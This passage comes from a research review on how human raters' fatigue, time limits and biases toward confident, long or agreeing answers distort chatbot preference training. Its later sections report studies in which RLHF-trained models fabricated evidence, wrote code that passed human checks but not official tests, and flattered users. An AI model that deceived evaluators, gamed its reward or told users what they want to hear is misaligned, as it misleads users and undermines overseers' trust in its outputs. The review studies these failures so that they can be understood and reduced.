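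The raters' standards changed little within a batch. They labelled the two batches on different days, and one rater's share of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The hidden repeats could not have revealed any real shift between batches, because each repeat appeared in the same batch as its original. The other rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and found 18% of its uses in 2026 papers annoying in a later set, up from 11.5%.

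The harm from a shift in raters' standards depends on the order of the items. Zamaraeva and colleagues shuffled old and new papers together, so a harsher standard applied equally to both and the comparison between them remained fair. If a developer has raters score one model in March and its successor in May, a harsher standard in May will make the successor look worse. Side-by-side comparisons would avoid that problem, but not the effects of a change in taste, such as a growing dislike of flattery.

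Removing difficult items may not make a rater's labels more consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled three Sumerian texts three times, months apart, and the disagreements between rounds were not concentrated in a few hard passages.

### Strain from distressing material

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained psychological strain changes what raters reward. Their hypothesis is that strained raters favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without conditions and put off any advice. In their model, the scores that a rater implicitly gives two answers depend on the rater's state, s. Each state therefore has its own Bradley-Terry probability, and the reward model learns from the average:

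`P(A beats B) = Σ w(s) × P(A beats B in state s)`

Here w(s) is the share of labels made by raters in state s, and Σ sums over all states. Suppose calm raters prefer a measured answer, A, to an effusive one, B, 80% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from strained raters, A wins 70% of the time (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). The gap between the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.85, and the reward model learns a preference that matches neither group's.

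Fatigue and other temporary states only add random error to ratings if they vary independently around a stable preference. But months of strain across much of a workforce would shift the average rating. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of disturbing prompts may also shift in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for unconditional validation will grow with exposure to material about abuse or self-harm. Nobody has yet tested this on preference data. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little from people who rank answers. Workers could bring the strain with them when they move from that work to ranking, or it could arise from ranking answers to prompts about abuse or self-harm. Testing the prediction requires companies' records of what each rater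 saw and when. It would lose support if preferences stayed stable as exposure grew, after researchers allowed for changes in topic, model and instructions.

### Comparisons of long AI answers

Very little research on fatigue involves the work that trains chatbots. A picture, a tweet or a mammogram takes seconds or about a minute to judge, whereas two long answers can take several minutes to read and longer to check. Some studies assume an effect instead of measuring one. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated raters whose performance fell by a preset 2% or 4% when tired.

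*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) concerns preference labels, and reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour for raters making a simple choice between two answers and by 0.03 an hour for raters using the paper's proposed method. Each group had only five people, so individual differences could easily account for the gap.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Individual raters' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers tracked these times to detect fatigue, and kept the labels of one unusually fast rater partly because that rater's pace was steady. However, a steady pace is weak evidence against fatigue, since agreement in the Setswana study fell most sharply after the students' speed had levelled off.

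*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured consistency most directly, by having ten people compare pairs of AI answers and judge the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgments were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer "much better". If raters make independent mistakes at the same rate each time, 68% self-agreement implies that about 20% of their labels are wrong. But the same figure could also result from a systematic shift, such as many raters coming to prefer shorter answers over the three days.

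## Time limits on rating tasks

Even an alert, consistent rater can run out of time. Vendors often set an estimated time for each kind of task and track how long each worker takes. *How is data work for AI counted*, from the German political foundation FES, lists average handling time among the most widely used metrics in data work.

### What raters say about timers

Much of the public evidence about timers is workers' testimony. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. Some 69% of those surveyed had to meet estimated times, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One worker for the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three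 hours, with no pay for extra minutes. A former worker for the platform Outlier described five-minute tasks that meant reading, grading and commenting on an essay-length text. On some projects a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing for it, so checking carefully can reduce a rater's pay.

These accounts describe how raters experience timers, but not how accurate their labels were. The organisers circulated the survey through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be over-represented, and many respondents did work other than comparing chatbot answers. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skip tasks or pass them on because the estimated time is too short, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. If some raters skip the hard tasks, the labels on those tasks come disproportionately from people who thought a quick look was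 enough, an effect that checks on finished labels would miss.

### Speed and accuracy in the drift-diffusion model

Psychologists describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, wobbling on the way because the evidence is noisy. If it reaches a, the person picks the better option, and if it reaches −a, the worse one. With the noise set to 1, the model gives:

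`accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(-2va))`

`mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)`

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The rate v is higher when the options differ clearly or the person knows the subject well. The threshold a is the amount of evidence the person wants before answering. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) describes how instructions to be fast or accurate change this threshold.

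For a rater with v = 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5, decisions take 1.91 units of time on average and are right 82% of the time. Halving the threshold to 0.75 cuts the average time by 72%, to 0.54 units, and lowers accuracy by 14 points, to 68%. The developer then needs about 4.6 times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better, so total decision time rises by about 30%, before counting the time needed to read the answers.

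The accuracy formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2va. Halving the threshold a halves every gap but doesn't change the order of the answers. Accuracy can fall towards 50% but not below it, so in this model rushing adds only random error.

Psychologists built the diffusion model for quick choices, so applying it to long reading tasks is an extrapolation. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, had in mind tasks that typically take under a second, and thought that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists further assumptions, including that the decision has a single stage and that the parameters stay constant throughout. A rater who reads two answers, looks up a drug and then rereads one of the answers violates both of these assumptions.

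### What a deadline cuts first

A deadline can also cause systematic error because raters work in those separate stages. They notice an answer's length, layout and tone almost immediately. Checking a fact or running the code comes last, so it is the first step they skip when time is short.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose that raters who look up the drug interaction choose the correct answer 90% of the time, while those who run out of time judge by warmth and choose it 40% of the time. If the time limit prevents the lookup in a fifth of cases, raters choose the correct answer in 80% of comparisons. If it prevents the lookup in nine-tenths of cases, they choose it in only 45%, so most labels favour the wrong answer.

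A five-minute limit may be enough to check one pair of answers but too short for any real check of the next. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that an AI system can write a literature review or a derivation in moments, while checking it may mean reading the sources or reproducing a result. Even a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. A fixed limit therefore favours answers whose mistakes take a long time to find.

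### Experiments on time and checking

Researchers often limit how long people have to judge AI answers. Wen and colleagues, for example, allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten minutes for a program. Few researchers vary the limit to measure its effect, and some of the clearest evidence comes from images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) tested 50,444 people on 149 real photographs and 450 AI-generated images, and randomised how long each image stayed on screen. People recognised the AI images 72% of the time after one second and 82% after 20 seconds.

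The change in shared error was larger. After one second, people did worse than chance on 43% of the AI images, compared with 17% after 20 seconds. Majority voting cannot correct mistakes on these images. Kamali and colleagues chose AI images that did not look artificial at first glance, so the one-second results are worse than they would be for a random selection. The clues were also in the images themselves, whereas a rater may have to check other sources to find mistakes in a chatbot's answer.

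*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time for a task were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of the material than people without enough time. But among those with enough time, people who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. More time helps raters less if they leave the checking to another AI system.

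Time pressure can also change the kind of mistakes people make without clearly changing their average accuracy. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and time pressure. Time pressure had no significant effect on their average error (p = 0.19). It also didn't make them more likely to abandon a good estimate for bad advice, which happened in about 7% of cases. But when they followed bad advice, their average error was 27.8 under time pressure and 19.4 without it. A fuller analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that time pressure significantly increased their reliance on the AI. The figures for bad advice come from few cases, but the pattern matters because experts who rely on the same wrong advice make the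 same mistake.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure over-relied on AI advice more when they saw it at the start than when it was presented in other ways. People without time pressure showed no such difference. Raters of chatbot answers also usually see the answer before working out their own.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting AI suggestions about data in tables. Those who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also changed more entries that were already right. People fixed about 77% of errors where the suggested value came from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that required understanding the annotation rules. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful people.

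Developers can also make checking faster, but some methods make people more likely to miss errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify answers that an AI system had extracted from articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation. Both aids made people faster. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanations were less likely to spot errors. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm.

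In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers assessed AI-written legal work of three intended quality levels. They took an average of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces and 4.73 minutes to score one with a rubric. The comparisons also identified the intended quality better, but about 66% of that advantage was associated with length, so the lawyers may partly have been choosing the longer piece.

### Cases where less time did no measurable harm

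Some experiments found that a time limit improved judgments. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowdworkers how relevant documents were to a search topic, and got the best agreement with expert labels at 25–30 seconds per document. In one experiment they spent 150 seconds of working time on each document, divided into anything from 25 judgments of six seconds to three of 50. These are the results for US workers, using the majority label:

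| Time per judgment | Judgments per document | Kappa with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 25 | 0.54 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0.61 |
| 50 seconds | 3 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 5 | 0.50 |

Much of the improvement in the timed conditions may have come from making workers look for longer, since they couldn't answer until the time was up. Without a limit, the median US worker spent only 13 seconds on a document, so a fixed 30 seconds more than doubled the usual viewing time. When Maddalena and colleagues set only a maximum, kappa was 0.49 at 15 seconds and 0.47 at 30 seconds, about the same as with no limit. Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet damage to the eyes, which are closer than the other topics to the questions experts now rate.

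Raters who take longer are not necessarily being more careful. They may be stuck or away from their desks. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that slower workers did better on some items and worse on others, and that time made no difference on a third group.

Evidence from software development also seems reassuring at first. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI tools. Code changes per developer roughly doubled, as did the number each reviewer handled. Yet neither the share of changes later reverted nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose.

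The company's code review had changed, however. The share of code changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Automated reviewers may have caught faults that busy people would have missed. Human reviewers have also been commenting less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes that used AI, and to 46% on those that did not.

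Review can also be poor when the revert rate is low, because developers revert a change only after someone notices the fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that a growing volume of changes lowers the share that is reverted. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage. A mistaken preference label is even harder to notice, since it does not make a program crash.

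### Response time as a measure of preference strength

Developers may also be able to estimate how strong a preference is from how long the rater takes to choose, without giving raters any extra work. In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference means a faster drift and a quicker choice. With the threshold at 1.5, raising the drift rate from 0.5 to 1 cuts the mean decision time from 1.91 to 1.36 units.

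The two formulas given earlier allow v/a to be estimated by subtracting the share of choices for the worse answer from the share for the better one, then dividing by the mean decision time. In the first example this is (0.818 − 0.182)/1.905, or 0.33, which equals 0.5/1.5. If the threshold stays fixed, the estimate is proportional to the strength of the preference.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship to train reward models, aiming to need fewer comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to groups of raters whose preferences, and therefore drift rates, differ. According to a proof in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a model cannot always infer what a new type of rater values from preference labels alone, but adding response times makes this possible in theory.

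In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trained reward models to give the faster choices larger score gaps. With simulated response times, this method needed only 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training. It did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of real ratings in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers. Ranking the pairs by how much their four raters agreed worked better, raising the score on the RewardBench 2 test by three percentage points.

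Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's rating times carry little information about preference because raters also had to state how strong each preference was, judge separate qualities and justify their choices. In the Setswana study, Abdulmumin and colleagues likewise found no link between labelling speed and agreement.

A time limit would make response times even harder to interpret. Suppose a rater with v = 0.5 hurries and lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.75. The estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.67, so a developer who assumed a fixed threshold would conclude that the preference had doubled in strength, when it had not changed. Kaufmann and colleagues compared each rater's times only with that rater's other times. This removes lasting differences in pace between people, but not the effect of a deadline that tightens partway through the job.

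## Confidence, length and flattery in the answers being judged

Even raters with plenty of time leave many claims unchecked. Looking up a drug interaction can take longer than reading both answers, so raters may instead judge an answer by whether it sounds confident, fills several tidy paragraphs or agrees with what the user already thought. Raters who rely on these cues tend to make systematic errors.

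### Inferring quality from visible cues

Psychologists describe this kind of inference with Egon Brunswik's lens model, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955. A judge cannot see a quality such as accuracy directly, so they infer it from visible cues. How well this works depends on how closely each cue correlates with the quality and how much weight the judge gives it. If confident answers are right slightly more often than cautious ones, a slight preference for confidence helps, but a strong preference leads raters to choose confident answers that are wrong over cautious ones that are right.

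A related problem is the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. A person's overall impression of something influences their ratings of its separate qualities, so a rater who likes an answer's tone may also score it as more accurate. Separate scores for accuracy and style may not help much, because the same impression can affect both.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the founding experiment on chatbot answers. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs, mostly from language models, for ten types of error, and another group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less.

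Some of the pairs were attention checks, in which one of the two answers responded to a different prompt. Raters scored that answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although there is no reason for an answer to a different prompt to contain more false statements than usual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then assumed the answer had other faults.

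For the main experiment, they gave models hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, or gave no instruction about style. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting outputs without seeing the instructions. The guidelines told those looking for errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A change of style might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. With refusals left out, the shares of answers containing a factual error were:

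| Style of answer | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. Even if every reported error was real, crowdworkers caught only roughly one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half of those in cautious answers.

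Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern. Raters who didn't check would miss errors in every style, but these raters reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers' figures are rough, since 300 examples across five styles is about 60 each, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for the small sample to explain.

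Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence than the error counts, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good.

Raters' sensitivity to tone can be useful if a model expresses doubt in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to all the wrong answers and none of the correct ones cut people's acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34% and hardly affected their acceptance of correct ones. A second version placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on wrong answers. When a hedge fell on a correct answer, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The differences in this second version were not statistically significant. If they are real, a model that accurately reports its uncertainty but is sometimes unsure of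 correct answers loses approval on those answers.

### Length and formatting

PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, can be used to compare what people say they value in an answer with what they reward. Participants first said how important seven qualities were to them, such as being factual or creative. They then wrote prompts, and up to four models answered each opening prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the ratings, from 1 to 100, that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers. They devised a rough text measure for each of the seven qualities and added five features the survey had not mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language.

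Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.9 more points, and in refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, and warnings and caveats with almost no change. Adding the five unmentioned features to a basic model raised the share of variation it explained from 19.5% to 23.1%. Adding the measures of the seven stated qualities instead raised it to 22.6%.

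This comparison makes length look somewhat more important than it is, because most of the text measures were poor. The measure of factual content, which counted numbers and capitalised words, had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was. People did perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, as the lens model would predict. But Chen and colleagues had no gold labels for accuracy, so the longer answers may really have been more informative.

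Part of the preference for length is personal taste, since participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But if these weights follow a bell curve, about nine in ten people reward longer answers, so recruiting a more varied group of raters would not cancel the preference.

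People still tend to prefer longer answers when they compare recent models. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues asked ten AI agents to train chatbots from the same starting model, then invited people at a conference and online to compare the results. Each visitor wrote a question or drew one from a bank, read two anonymous answers and voted. Of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of unequal length, 72% went to the longer one. The longer answer won 57% of votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks.

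Longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. When Huang and colleagues estimated these influences together, lists and bold text had larger effects than length, and the effect of length was no longer clearly different from zero. In a second round of voting, length had a clear effect and bold text had none. Voters reward some mixture of length and formatting, but estimates of how much each contributes are unstable.

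Huang and colleagues think voters wanted complete, detailed answers, and results from the lowest-rated chatbot in the first round support this. About a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. After further training, its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or fragments of words), and it went from 207 rating points below a reference model to 35 below. The ratings include a statistical correction for length and formatting, so the longer answers probably contained something people valued besides extra words.

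Researchers cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of content using votes on ordinary answers. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the exaggerated feature, so that both versions in a pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with reward models' choices.

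On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, which had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. For lists, however, people mostly agreed with the reward models, which scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time.

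A reward model can learn to favour features that people mildly dislike, because those features appear alongside other things in its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Some of those answers may have been preferred because they were better organised or more expert, but the reward model can learn to reward the list or the technical term instead. Little else differed in the rewritten pairs, so people were judging the feature largely by itself.

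People favoured jargon less and lists more in these pairs than in the training data, while their response to length was largely the same. However, the judging conditions were unusually good. For four of the five features, participants had passed a screening test for AI tasks, had to justify each choice in writing and could judge no more than three pairs per feature. A rater judging the hundredth pair of the day may notice padding less easily.

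### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In a 2023 study of sycophancy and human feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that people can prefer answers that match the user's views even when those answers are no more truthful, according to the summary in Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Later experiments measured how people respond to chatbots that agree with them.

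Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most human readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated answers that took their side 9% higher in quality than answers that did not, and trusted the agreeing chatbot more. They described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one, so they did not seem to recognise its agreement as a bias.

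These results may exaggerate how much people like agreement. In the live conversations, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have rated the agreeing chatbot higher because they disliked being condemned. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) can separate liking agreement from disliking condemnation because it compares an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with a challenging one, while keeping the instructions on tone and formatting identical.

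Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot with no such instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

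People nevertheless rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. The flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. On one benchmark, the ordinary version matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The policy questions had no correct answers, so people were not choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so Naveed and Fain cannot say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

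Heavy flattery can even lower people's opinion of a chatbot. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) presented about 1,000 people with responses to conflicts at work or in private life. The responses ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive responses and fell once the praise became strong. Perceived warmth usually followed a similar pattern, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again for the most effusive responses.

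The experiments suggest that chatbots lose more approval by criticising or contradicting people than they gain by praising them. Obvious flattery puts many people off, but they can mistake mild agreement for good judgment. Ordinary users who give a thumbs up or down are judging answers to their own questions, so this bias could easily affect them. Contracted raters usually read a stranger's prompt and have less at stake, but they may be biased too, since Cheng and colleagues found the same 9% difference when people only imagined being in the dispute.

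### When a preference for confidence or length is reasonable

An answer's confidence carries some information about whether it is correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a clear form and in a form with key information missing. Answers containing a hedge such as "I think" were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one.

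These figures give an estimate of how often a rater could pick the right answer from tone alone. Suppose the rater knows nothing about the subject and sees one right answer and one wrong one. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If the two answers hedge independently at those rates, exactly one of them contains a hedge in about 30% of pairs. In those pairs, choosing the answer without a hedge is correct about 72% of the time. In the other 70%, both answers hedge or neither does, so the rater has to guess. The overall success rate is therefore 57%.

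Confidence therefore deserves some weight, but not much, and three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. It can also become a less reliable sign of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues showed that a hidden instruction can make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate, and a model trained on approval can learn to sound confident because raters favor it. Trusting confidence can then mislead raters, even if it was sensible when they formed the habit.

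Preferring longer answers can also be reasonable, since a fuller answer is often more useful. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. Someone who likes detail or a friendly tone is not making a mistake by choosing it.

To tell a bias from a reasonable taste, researchers can prepare four versions of an answer: correct and confident, correct and cautious, wrong and confident, and wrong and cautious. Raters then say which of two versions they prefer and, separately, which is more accurate. When two versions make the same claims, any effect of tone on the accuracy judgment is a bias. If tone affects only which version raters prefer, that may be a reasonable taste.

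The Bradley-Terry formula shows how the comparisons fit together. Suppose that raters judging accuracy weigh answers as in the earlier worked case, with 0.8 for being correct and 1.2 for sounding confident:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| Correct or wrong, in the same tone | 69% |
| Confident or cautious, both correct | 77% |
| Correct and cautious, or wrong and confident | 40% |

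The second figure would be 50% without a bias.

Changing an answer's tone without changing its claims is difficult. "Ibuprofen weakens this medicine" and "ibuprofen may weaken this medicine" differ in meaning as well as tone, and the cautious version is more accurate if the evidence is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues compared raters' judgments with careful labels, but their models wrote a new answer for each style, so the claims changed too. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the content much more similar between versions, but asked people only which answer they preferred.

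Agreement is easier to isolate because researchers can keep the answer the same and change only the opinion in the user's prompt. Suppose one version of the prompt says the user believes ibuprofen is safe with the tablet, and another says the user suspects it is not. The answer is equally accurate in both cases, so if raters judge it more accurate when it matches the user's belief, they are biased towards agreement.

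## How training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Raters who trust a confident tone approve some wrong answers, and training on their approval can make the chatbot produce more answers with faults they tend to miss. If the developer then collects more ratings, the new raters have to judge answers from a chatbot that was rewarded for errors similar raters didn't catch.

The false positive rate can therefore rise even if raters are as able and careful as before. Suppose they accept 20% of wrong answers with an obvious fault and 70% of those with a hidden one. If 80 of 100 wrong answers have an obvious fault and 20 have a hidden one, raters accept 30 of the 100. If training reverses the mix, so that 20 have an obvious fault and 80 have a hidden one, they accept 60.

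### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured people's judgments of a model's answers before and after such training. In the reading task, the model picked one of two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, then argued for it. Three to five people had determined the correct answer by reading the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test for the problem, 34 on average.

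The model for each task had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

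In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Their pay ranged from $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence to $1 for a wrong one. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

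Approval rose with all three rewards, but correctness hardly changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

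Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

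Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's fabrications were more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often, and its causal errors were subtler. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow and avoided the obvious mistakes people look for first. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator found its mistake because the code was laid out more clearly.

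Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, as a comparison. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The problem therefore came largely from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward that could not see the story

The training code suggests a less alarming reading of the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the story, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same answer letter for about 98%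 of questions.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues said they intentionally limited the reward model's information, because real raters cannot read everything either. This is partly justified, since a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But a rater with the passage open can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The original experiment is therefore an extreme case, in which the reward carries almost no information about correctness.

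Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether their model's remaining wrong answers were unusually convincing. Even if they were, better accuracy could outweigh the harm. If the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, then with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, people would approve about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers before training and about 20 after.

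The programming result also has weaknesses. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part with those problems fixed. The reward also came from a rule that imitated raters. The result shows how a model can learn to pass the checks people usually make, but a reward model trained on real verdicts might teach it something different. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' skill or test other kinds of task.

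### When training amplifies agreement

Training can make a chatbot worse if the reward favours wrong answers on some prompts, even if the reward partly depends on correctness. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

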